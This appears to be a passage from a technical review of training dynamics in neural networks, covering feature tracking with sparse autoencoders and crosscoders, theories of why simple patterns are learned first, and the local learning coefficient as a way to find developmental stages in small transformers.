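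The researchers distinguish token-level features, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related words. One concept-level feature responded to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". They inspected a sample of 256 features and found three patterns over the course of training. Some token-level features kept their meaning, some features shifted to a new meaning, and some responded to apparently unrelated text at first but later to one word or concept. One feature for "firm" initially responded to both firm mattresses and law firms, and ended up responding mainly to companies.

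To measure how features form without relying on these judgements, the researchers took the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate a feature most strongly in the final model. They ran the same texts through every earlier checkpoint and calculated

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

If the 25 texts have an average similarity of 0.7 and random texts 0.2, the progress measure is 0.5. For most concept-level features, this number was low at first, rose gradually and then levelled off. Token-level features usually scored high from the beginning. Like the restricted loss in studies of grokking, the measure depends on the finished model, so it shows when the final grouping of these texts appeared but would miss a feature that existed for a while and then vanished.

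The directions of the features also changed. Early in training, most were quite different from their final directions. They then turned rapidly and settled late. Many kept drifting after the texts that activated the features had stopped changing in meaning. This is possible because a direction has no fixed meaning on its own. If the direction for "century" rotates and the later layers that use it adjust at the same time, the model can use the feature as before. Researchers who save a direction from one checkpoint and apply it to another may therefore conclude that a feature has disappeared when only its direction has changed.

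Part of this drift could come from the further training of each SAE, which might move its directions even if the model didn't change. Continuing to train an SAE on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much drift to expect from SAE training alone.

Features learned at the start may also occupy the dictionary and leave no room for new ones. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, starting from the final model, and got the same overall pattern. This supports their account of features in general, but it doesn't show that feature 16 has the same history in both directions, which would be a stronger test of the tracking. They acknowledge that strict tracking isn't feasible, because features can merge, checkpoints can be far apart and the same index can come to represent a different feature. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way early in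 training, which disrupted the tracking at that point.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations that the same text produces at every checkpoint and calculates one activity fᵢ(x) for each feature. Every feature then has a separate direction dᵢᵗ for each checkpoint t. In the standard form, the loss is

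L = Σₜ ‖xᵗ − x̂ᵗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₜ ‖dᵢᵗ‖

where xᵗ is the list of activations at checkpoint t and x̂ᵗ is its reconstruction. The directions can have any length here, and the second term makes length costly. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct an early checkpoint, its direction there shrinks towards zero. So a feature whose lengths are 0 at step 500, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 143,000 seems to have formed between the first two checkpoints and grown stronger afterwards. The angle between its directions at two checkpoints shows how far it has rotated.

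In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. They found that most features begin to form around a particular point, while more complex ones appear later. They also used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's answers, to link feature development to task performance. They related these findings to earlier evidence that transformers learn in two stages, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

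Like SAE-Track, they found that complex features form late. But many of their features start to form at the same point, which suggests a transition in the model as a whole, while SAE-Track's curves rise gradually. Both could be right if features start to form together and then develop slowly.

*Crosscoding Through Time* applies crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and measures how much each feature matters to a task at each checkpoint. In Pythia, features developed from detectors for particular tokens into detectors for grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. One feature, which responded to the token "man", had 52 per cent of its total effect at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens, 1 per cent after 4 billion and 46 per cent after 286 billion. The model may have stopped using this feature and later returned to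 it, or a different feature in the dictionary may have covered the same information at 4 billion tokens.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares several kinds of dictionary on the unembedding of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints could reconstruct each one, but they needed far more active features, and their features had no shared numbering. A dictionary that spanned the checkpoints worked for early and late ones with the same set of features, but it needed many more parameters because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder.

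| Method | What makes a feature "the same" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | It is the best match in the next dictionary | False matches, births and deaths |
| SAE-Track | It keeps its index as training continues | The index drifts to another feature |
| Crosscoder | One activity value describes it at every checkpoint | A feature that changes meaning gets blurred or split |

The crosscoder uses the same activity fᵢ(x) at every checkpoint, so a feature can't respond to both senses of "firm" at one checkpoint and only to the company sense at another. The crosscoder has to approximate such a change or use several features for it. The penalty on length can also remove a weak early version of a feature, which would make the feature appear to form later than it did.

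### Dictionaries that vary and features that aren't learned

Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs. Researchers often check for it by retraining a dictionary with several seeds and comparing how well each version reconstructs the activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports consistently good reconstructions across three seeds, and *Learning to Read Out* also finds that the seed makes little difference to reconstruction. But two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well using different features. To support a claim about when one feature formed, researchers would need to find that feature with several seeds and date it to a similar point in training each time.

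Even a feature that recurs across checkpoints may not be something the model has learned. Xu and colleagues found token-level features at checkpoint 0, before any training. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random list of numbers, and the layers pass much of this on. All occurrences of "century" therefore have similar activations, and an SAE can find a "century" feature in the untrained network. Anyone who first looked at step 1,000 might conclude that the model had learned the feature by then.

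Researchers can check the untrained model for the feature and also ablate it at each checkpoint to see when the model's predictions start to depend on it. The "century" direction exists at step 0, but removing it would not make predictions worse until later parts of the network had learned to use it.

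## Why some things are learned before others

Dahiya and Blondin couldn't explain why Pythia models learn to copy a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. Researchers have developed several theories to explain this kind of order, mostly by studying networks far simpler than Pythia, where they can calculate when learning will happen or repeat a training run thousands of times.

### Strong patterns first

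Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A "deep linear" network omits these functions, so it can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* because the loss still plateaus and drops suddenly during training, and the mathematics is simple enough to solve.

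They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. A mode links a group of inputs to a group of outputs, and its strength s (a singular value of the correlation matrix) measures how much of the data it accounts for. In a network with one hidden layer, let p be the weight that carries a mode into that layer and q the weight that carries it out. The network has then learned the mode to a strength of a = pq. Gradient descent on the error ½(s − pq)² changes the weights at the rates

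τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t is training time and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If the two weights start out small and equal, p² + q² is 2a, so

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = e^(2st/τ)

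The mode starts at a₀ and reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The table compares two modes that both start at 0.001.

| Strength of the mode | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| s = 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

When the strong mode reaches half strength, the weak one has reached only 1.4 per cent of its strength. In a network with a single layer of weights, both modes would reach half strength at about 0.69τ. The order therefore depends on having two layers whose weights multiply each other, and on a small starting value. Lowering the starting value to 0.000001 delays the halfway points to 2.49τ and 6.91τ, but each rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes as long as before, so the change looks more sudden only because the wait before it is longer.

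*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this result to explain why networks, like children, tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The network first learns the mode that all four share, which has a strength of about 2.6, then the difference between animals and plants, with a strength of 1.7, and then the difference between the canary and the salmon, with a strength of 1.

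Such a network also temporarily makes a mistake that nothing in the data supports. The salmon, like the canary, is a living thing and an animal, so the first two modes each add 0.25 to the prediction that the salmon can fly. The mode that separates the two animals subtracts 0.5, but the network learns it last. If every mode starts at 0.001, the prediction rises to nearly 0.4 before returning to zero. This never happens in a single-layer network. The dip in name prediction has a similar shape, though it may have a different cause.

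### Plateaus near saddle points

When p and q are both zero, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, even though raising the two weights together would lower the loss. Such a point is a saddle. Gradient descent moves slowly near a saddle because the slope is small, which produces a plateau. With modes of strength 3 and 1, the loss starts near 5, falls to about 0.5 when the network learns the strong mode, and stays there for a time because the network is near a second saddle, where the weak mode's weights are still almost zero. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. The example that Singh and colleagues used to explain the induction-head plateau, in which three numbers had to multiply to 1, works the same way with one more factor.

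Much of the calculation doesn't carry over to transformers because it assumes uncorrelated inputs, modes that don't interact, and a very small learning rate. Words in a text are correlated, and attention changes which words the model combines, so a transformer has no fixed list of modes to learn one by one. Saxe and colleagues found that their curves were a reasonable approximation for one small nonlinear network, but warned that this probably depends on the task.

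The size of the starting weights also matters in nonlinear networks. If a network's outputs are scaled up enough, its weights barely move during training and it learns almost no new features. Simon and colleagues call this the "lazy" regime, as opposed to the "rich" regime, in which features change. Step-by-step learning happens in the rich regime, and smaller starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on the squared weights all strengthen it.

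Theorists have begun to extend the analysis to attention. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a simplified attention model with very small starting weights. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay near their starting size because the leading term in their growth is zero at the origin, while the other weights grow along one dominant direction. The model therefore learns something about which tokens to predict before it learns where to attend. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses several softmax attention heads at once, whereas most earlier work needed a simpler form of attention. Its task is still artificial, with some past positions mattering more than others. Barez and colleagues don't think the link between saddles and the transitions in realistic transformers is fully established.

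### Simple statistics before complex ones

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that nonlinear networks often learn an essentially linear classifier first. It leaves open why this happens and how to measure the complexity that increases afterwards.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) looks at the data instead of the function being learned. For images, the simplest statistic is the mean, which is the average value of each pixel. The covariance describes which pairs of pixels tend to vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. The researchers made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The crudest matched only the mean and covariance of each class, and the other two were increasingly realistic. They trained copies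 of one network, with the same starting parameters, on the real photographs and on each imitation.

All the copies were tested on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real data. The copies trained on better imitations did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So during the first 50 steps, the network seemed to gain nothing from any detail beyond the mean and covariance.

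They also derived the order in which a single neuron learns to use the statistics of its data. It first separates two classes by the difference between their means, then corrects for covariance, and only then uses higher-order statistics. The neuron's boundary is always straight, so its function never becomes more complex. Training changes which information in the data determines where the boundary goes.

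Two networks can have equal accuracy for different reasons, so Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) looked for more direct evidence in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted the pixel values of pictures from one class to match the typical values of another. A picture of a Pekinese adjusted to match goldfish still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, the networks tended to assign such pictures to the class they had been adjusted to match, most strongly around step 512.

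In another test, the team generated images that shared only a class's mean and covariance and were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. Networks classified them well early in training and then lost the ability. The early success is strong evidence that networks relied on simple statistics at that stage, because removing everything else barely reduced their accuracy.

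Belrose and colleagues suggest a reason why networks learn simpler statistics of the data first. They write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic. At the start of training, the terms for higher-order statistics should be much smaller, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more by learning the simpler ones. The argument depends on how the network's derivatives behave during training, so it makes this order plausible but doesn't prove it.

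### From single words to longer sequences

The same paper proves that, for text, these statistics correspond to the frequencies of n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A language model should therefore learn how common each token is, then which tokens follow which, and then longer sequences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned only the frequencies of single tokens might predict "the" or a comma. A model that has also learned the frequencies of pairs would give "is" a higher probability than "are", because "cabinet" is singular.

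Researchers had already seen the beginning of this order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that predictions first approached the frequencies of single tokens, then shifted towards the frequencies of token pairs, and later moved away from those too. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that different models learn grammatical rules in a similar order, and that changing the training data made little difference to that order.

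*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested the pattern on more than 1,400 checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by those for sequences of two, three, four and five words. To check that the models hadn't memorised the test sentences, the researchers excluded any that appeared in the training data.

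They then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and how similar its meaning was to that of the context. At the peak of single-word learning, these explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation. That share later fell, most for large models, but stayed above 50 per cent. Large models' predictions also moved further from single-word frequencies than small models' did.

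Since three different architectures went through the same phases, Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the order. They tested Mamba and RWKV only at small sizes and on about 2 billion tokens, so this is less certain for larger versions.

In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found sets of parameters in trained transformers that are necessary and sufficient for predictions based on pairs of tokens, which models learn to make early in training. According to Michaelov and colleagues, these sets persist through training but become less effective and less distinct. They also cite evidence that heads which copy sequences from the context, such as induction heads, appear only after a model has learned the common sequences in its training data.

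*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use several definitions of "simple" that aren't equivalent, including one based on how rapidly a function varies with its input. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length. On their account, a network is biased towards whichever solution minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of the solution itself and one of the data given that solution.

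Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves only 0.1. The total description lengths, counting both the rule and the remaining uncertainty, are equal at 2,250 examples. An ideal compressor would use the shortcut on smaller datasets and the better rule on larger ones. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This explains which solution a network reaches with a given amount of data, much like the critical dataset size in grokking, but it explains less about the order of learning within one run on a fixed dataset.

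### Tasks with no reward for partial progress

Some tasks have nothing simple for a network to learn first. One is parity, the task in Michaud and colleagues' dataset, where the network must tell whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The table shows every case for three bits.

| First two bits | Answer if the third bit is 0 | Answer if the third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Even | Odd |
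| 0, 1 | Odd | Even |
| 1, 0 | Odd | Even |
| 1, 1 | Even | Odd |

Suppose a network must tell whether three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Whatever the first two bits are, the third can make the answer odd or even, so a network that uses only the first two is right half the time, no better than if it ignored all three. The task gets harder when the three bits are hidden among many others. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a guess that includes two of the right bits scores the same as one that includes none.

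In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network could still learn such tasks, with up to four relevant bits out of 30. In most cases, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The number of training steps needed was close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning methods.

In a million runs, no network succeeded early, although a random search would sometimes have done so by chance. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting parameters and much less on which examples it saw. Both results suggest that the networks were making steady progress during the plateau.

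That progress is possible because the gradient contains information that isn't visible in the accuracy. One example is a single neuron with five inputs, each +1 or −1, two of which determine the parity. The neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise, and all its weights start at 1. The loss falls as the output becomes more correlated with the right answer. Barak and colleagues' formula gives the slope of the loss, averaged over all 32 possible inputs, as −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each irrelevant one. Gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three, even though one neuron of this kind can't compute the parity.

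The difference between these slopes is called a Fourier gap. It shrinks quickly as the number of bits grows, so it takes many examples to detect, but small updates in the right direction add up. Barak and colleagues proved that these updates are enough for a two-layer network to learn the task, given suitable starting weights and very large batches. In experiments, even batches of one example often worked, which the proof doesn't explain.

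They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies several sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, so the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent. To track progress in ordinary networks, they measured the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while accuracy was flat, and behaved differently when the labels were random.

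Some networks with polynomial activation functions had no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task. Nobody knows how much of language resembles parity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a related result in which researchers used transformers' strong preference for simple functions to build noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn.

### How the data changes the order

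If the order depends on the strength of patterns in the data, changing the data should change what a network learns first. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning needed bursts of items and many rare classes. They used sequences of characters and labels, the kind Singh and colleagues later adopted. In a "bursty" sequence, the character in the question had already appeared several times with its label, so the network could copy the answer. Rare classes helped because a network takes longer to memorise labels it seldom sees. With few classes or little burstiness, the network mostly stored the labels in its parameters. It could both learn in context and store labels when a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language.

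Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied how language models learn facts from invented biographies, which gave each person attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their loss then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone, without any information about individuals. They learned which attributes belonged to which person only after this plateau.

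During the plateau, the models were forming the attention circuit that brings information about a person's name to the position where the answer is needed. To test whether the lack of this circuit was delaying learning, the researchers trained new models with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. Patterns from later in the earlier run's plateau shortened the plateau in the new models. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The circuit and the stored facts about people are of little use without each other, so this may be another case of parts that have to develop together.

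Earlier training can also change when a model learns a skill. *Logic Before Language* trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The model reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent on 17 simple tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random parameters. On a broad grammar test, both models improved early and their scores stayed close, so the logic training helped with some skills much more than others.

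Early data can also have a permanent effect. Achille and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred photographs and then switched to sharp ones. The networks recovered if the switch came early, but if it came too late, their accuracy stayed lower even after many more epochs of sharp images. They called the sensitive stage a critical learning period, by analogy with animals whose vision never fully develops if they can't see properly when young. Starting with upside-down images did no comparable lasting harm. Refinetti and colleagues note that the irreversible damage came especially from deficits in low-level statistics, which networks learn first.

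By contrast, when Ranadive and colleagues suppressed class-selective neurons for the first few epochs, their network caught up. A network can evidently recover from some early disturbances but not others, so researchers have to test for a sensitive early period separately for each kind of change.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

In the theories of deep linear networks and parity, as in the induction-head experiments and perhaps in factual recall, parts that multiply each other have to grow together. This explains why a plateau can end suddenly without a sudden change in the data or the training settings.

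The theories disagree about what determines which things a network learns first. In the theory of deep linear networks it is the strength of a pattern, for Refinetti and Belrose it is the order of the statistic, and in the quantisation model it is how often a skill is needed. These factors are hard to separate in ordinary text, because single-token frequencies are simple and also account for a large part of the loss. Parity tasks separate frequency of use from the order of the statistic. The relevant bits determine the answer to every example, yet the network learns them late, so frequency of use can't be the whole explanation.

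The amount of data alone can't determine when a model enters each phase. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained processed only about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia, and they generally entered each phase in fewer steps. They therefore needed far fewer tokens, although they were also trained on different text.

Most of the theories explained a pattern that researchers had already seen. Simulations had shown that networks learn broad categories first, long before Saxe and colleagues derived why. Their earlier paper did make a new prediction, but about the speed of learning rather than its order. It predicted that, with suitable starting weights, the number of training steps would level off as networks got deeper, and experiments on linear networks with up to 100 layers confirmed this. Belrose and colleagues devised new tests of the idea that networks learn simple statistics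 first, and image networks behaved as predicted. The Pythia language models' loss on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs fell and then rose, as in the image networks, but it later fell again because the models had learned to pick up such patterns from the context.

We can't predict from these results when a particular mechanism, such as name suppression, will appear in a language model, but they do suggest an experiment. If copying comes first because it is the stronger pattern in ordinary text, adding more name-prediction examples should reduce its lead. Dahiya and Blondin removed the dip in their small models by adding such examples, but they had not set out to test this theory.

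## Measuring development through the geometry of the loss

The progress measures for grokking worked because Nanda and colleagues already knew which algorithm the finished network used. Researchers in developmental interpretability, in its narrow sense, want to do without that knowledge. They first divide a training run into stages, then look for what changed inside the model during each one. Their main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss changes when a checkpoint's parameters vary slightly. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in general. Most of the papers that apply it to neural network training come from one group of researchers around the research organisation Timaeus.

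### Many parameter settings, one function

If a network multiplies its input by a weight p and then by a weight q, its output depends on the weights only through their product. So p = 1 and q = 2 give the same function as p = 4 and q = 0.5, and the weights can move along a curve without changing any output. In larger networks, the weights can change in many more ways without affecting the output. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

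Classical statistics mostly assumes that no two parameter settings give the same predictions. A model is "regular" if it meets this assumption and a related technical condition, and "singular" otherwise. The complexity of a regular model depends on its number of parameters, but this number is a poor measure of a neural network's complexity because many of the parameters may have no effect on its predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes adapting Watanabe's measure of complexity to a single solution.

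They start from a minimum of the loss and consider the volume V of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, usually according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (At some minima the formula needs an extra logarithmic factor.) With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

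| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

The loss 100w² is much steeper than w², but as the loss threshold falls, the range of w that stays below it shrinks at the same rate for both, so the LLC doesn't measure steepness. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC. When parameters affect the loss separately, their contributions add up, so a regular model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2. Parameters that interact can give much lower values. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4 at the origin, compared with 3/4 for w₁² + w₂⁴.

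A solution with a low LLC is called degenerate, because its parameters can vary a lot in some directions without raising the loss much. The LLC also measures complexity. Halving an already small ε requires about λ more bits to specify the parameters, so a solution with a high LLC takes more information to specify.

### Why the theory predicts stages

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian inference, which begins with a probability for every parameter setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts each new example. After n examples, the probability of the region around a minimum depends on its free energy

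F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the minimum. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term favours accurate solutions and the second favours simple ones, but the first grows faster as examples accumulate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 30. The simple solution's free energy is lower by about 35 after 5,000 examples, but the complex solution's is lower by about 101 after 20,000. Their free energies are equal at about 9,100 examples. Over a span of about 1,000 examples around that point, the odds shift from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the complex one. The theory therefore predicts fairly sudden switches in which the loss falls and the LLC rises.

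### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from a random walk around the checkpoint:

1. Record the loss at the checkpoint's parameters, w*.
2. Take many small steps from w*. Each step combines random noise, a push downhill calculated from a small batch of data, and a pull back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the walk, often leaving out the earliest steps.
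4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

As a formula, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average L(w) − L(w*)]

where n is the number of examples and β, normally 1/log n, weakens the downhill push so that the walk explores more widely. The walk approximately samples parameters with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where γ is the strength of the pull. If the loss is w² and there is no pull, the average loss of these samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is exactly 1/2. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), and the estimate is 1/4.

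Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose true values have been derived mathematically. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values aren't known for ordinary nonlinear networks of similar size, so researchers mostly compare estimates with one another. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy.

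The results depend on the settings of the walk. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways it can fail. If the downhill push is too strong, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the average has settled, and if the pull is too weak, the walk escapes to a better solution nearby. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull has to be weak enough for the walk to explore one minimum but strong enough to keep it from reaching neighbouring ones. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so researchers have to test them at both.

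The pull can also bias the estimate. For the loss w², the average loss with a pull is 1/(2nβ + γ), so a pull of γ = 2nβ gives an estimate of 1/4 instead of 1/2. For 100w², the same pull gives 0.495. A strong pull thus makes the estimate depend on steepness, which isn't supposed to affect the LLC. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull ad hoc and proposes a different measure of volume that doesn't need it.

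The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. The walk might go downhill, which would make the estimate too low or even negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but a strong enough pull would stabilise any estimate, accurate or not. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a minimum at the current parameters, but they leave the question open. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) respond to doubts about accuracy by saying that the order of the estimates is probably right even when the values are not.

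Computing time is another obstacle. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of a language model with only 3 million parameters took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU. Hoogland and colleagues found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure would take about 38,000 GPU-hours for Pico's largest model, which took 7,465 GPU-hours to train. When the team used fewer walks, each extra run of the small model needed only about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI processor.

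### Stages in two small transformers

The 3-million-parameter model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs, and it learned to predict ordinary text. Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that performed linear regression in context. Each training sequence contained inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict the next output.

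They smoothed each model's LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it was momentarily flat, on the idea that the model settles briefly near one solution before moving to the next. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internals that coincided with each stage.

| Model | Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
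| Language | LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model uses word position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| Language | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | LM5 | From 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
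| Regression | LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to use the context |
| Regression | LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Performance worsens on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
| Regression | LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The loss of weights spreads to earlier normalisation layers |
| Regression | LR5 | From 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The loss curve clearly shows only two of these eight boundaries, the ones at either end of LR2. The other two in the regression model and all four in the language model are hard to see without the LLC.

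Some of the matches are quite precise. Removing the language model's information about word position made almost no difference until the end of LM1, after which it did increasing harm. During LM2, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. This resembles the hidden progress in grokking, although the researchers had to know which heads to examine.

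The LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4, which wouldn't happen if training only switched between solutions of increasing complexity. In the regression model, the lost weights plausibly explain the falls, because losing them makes the output insensitive to many other parameters. The fall in LM3 has no clear explanation. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, so the falls don't contradict the theory, but nobody has worked out when such falls should happen.

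One could object that the team matched the stages to events after the fact. Researchers already expected a language model to learn token pairs, then longer sequences, then induction, and with enough measurements something will probably change during any long stretch of training. Checking how well randomly placed boundaries match the same events would show how impressive the match is. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat the curve has to be, and whether the slope is taken over training steps or their logarithm.

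In reply, Hoogland and colleagues say that once these choices are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement. They found LM1 to LM4 in all five language-model runs with different seeds, and all five regression stages in all five runs of the regression model. The last language-model stage was less consistent and split into two in three of the runs. Ordinary curvature measures based on the Hessian revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries. So the stages are a repeatable feature of these two models' LLC curves, but the experiment doesn't show that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure, or the other way round.

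Essential dynamics is another way to look for stages of training without knowing the mechanism. Researchers run every checkpoint on the same inputs, list each checkpoint's outputs, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the lists vary most. Each checkpoint becomes a point, and the run becomes a curve whose turns may mark changes in behaviour. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots several runs on the same axes to study models that temporarily behave like ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The curves can mislead, because PCA can also turn a random walk into smooth loops.

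### Single heads and particular kinds of text

One LLC for a whole model shows that something changed but not where. Wang and colleagues therefore defined "refined" LLCs and measured them in the same kind of two-layer language model. To get a value for one attention head, they let the walk change only that head's parameters. To get a value for one kind of text, such as computer code, they calculated the loss on that text alone.

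They first sorted the heads by behaviour into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, typically three or four, sometimes with other tokens in between. The heads' LLC curves started out similar and separated during training, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves put the heads into groups that matched the four types. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams had higher LLCs, while heads that did something simple, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. The model has only 16 heads, so this is a modest test, but it's better evidence than matching a handful of stages to known events.

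The refined LLCs also revealed a difference between the model's two induction heads. The heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, which the researchers took to mean that it specialised in patterns common in code. To check this, they ablated each head and looked at the examples where the loss rose most. The examples for that head contained more punctuation and symbols, as expected, although this check relied on reading selected examples.

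Wang and colleagues also made a larger discovery, which they call the multigram circuit. They suspected that heads in the first layer memorise simple multigrams early in training, then do less of this and instead help the second layer with harder ones. To test this, they used a one-layer model's predictions as text containing only simple multigrams. On this text, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall during LM3.

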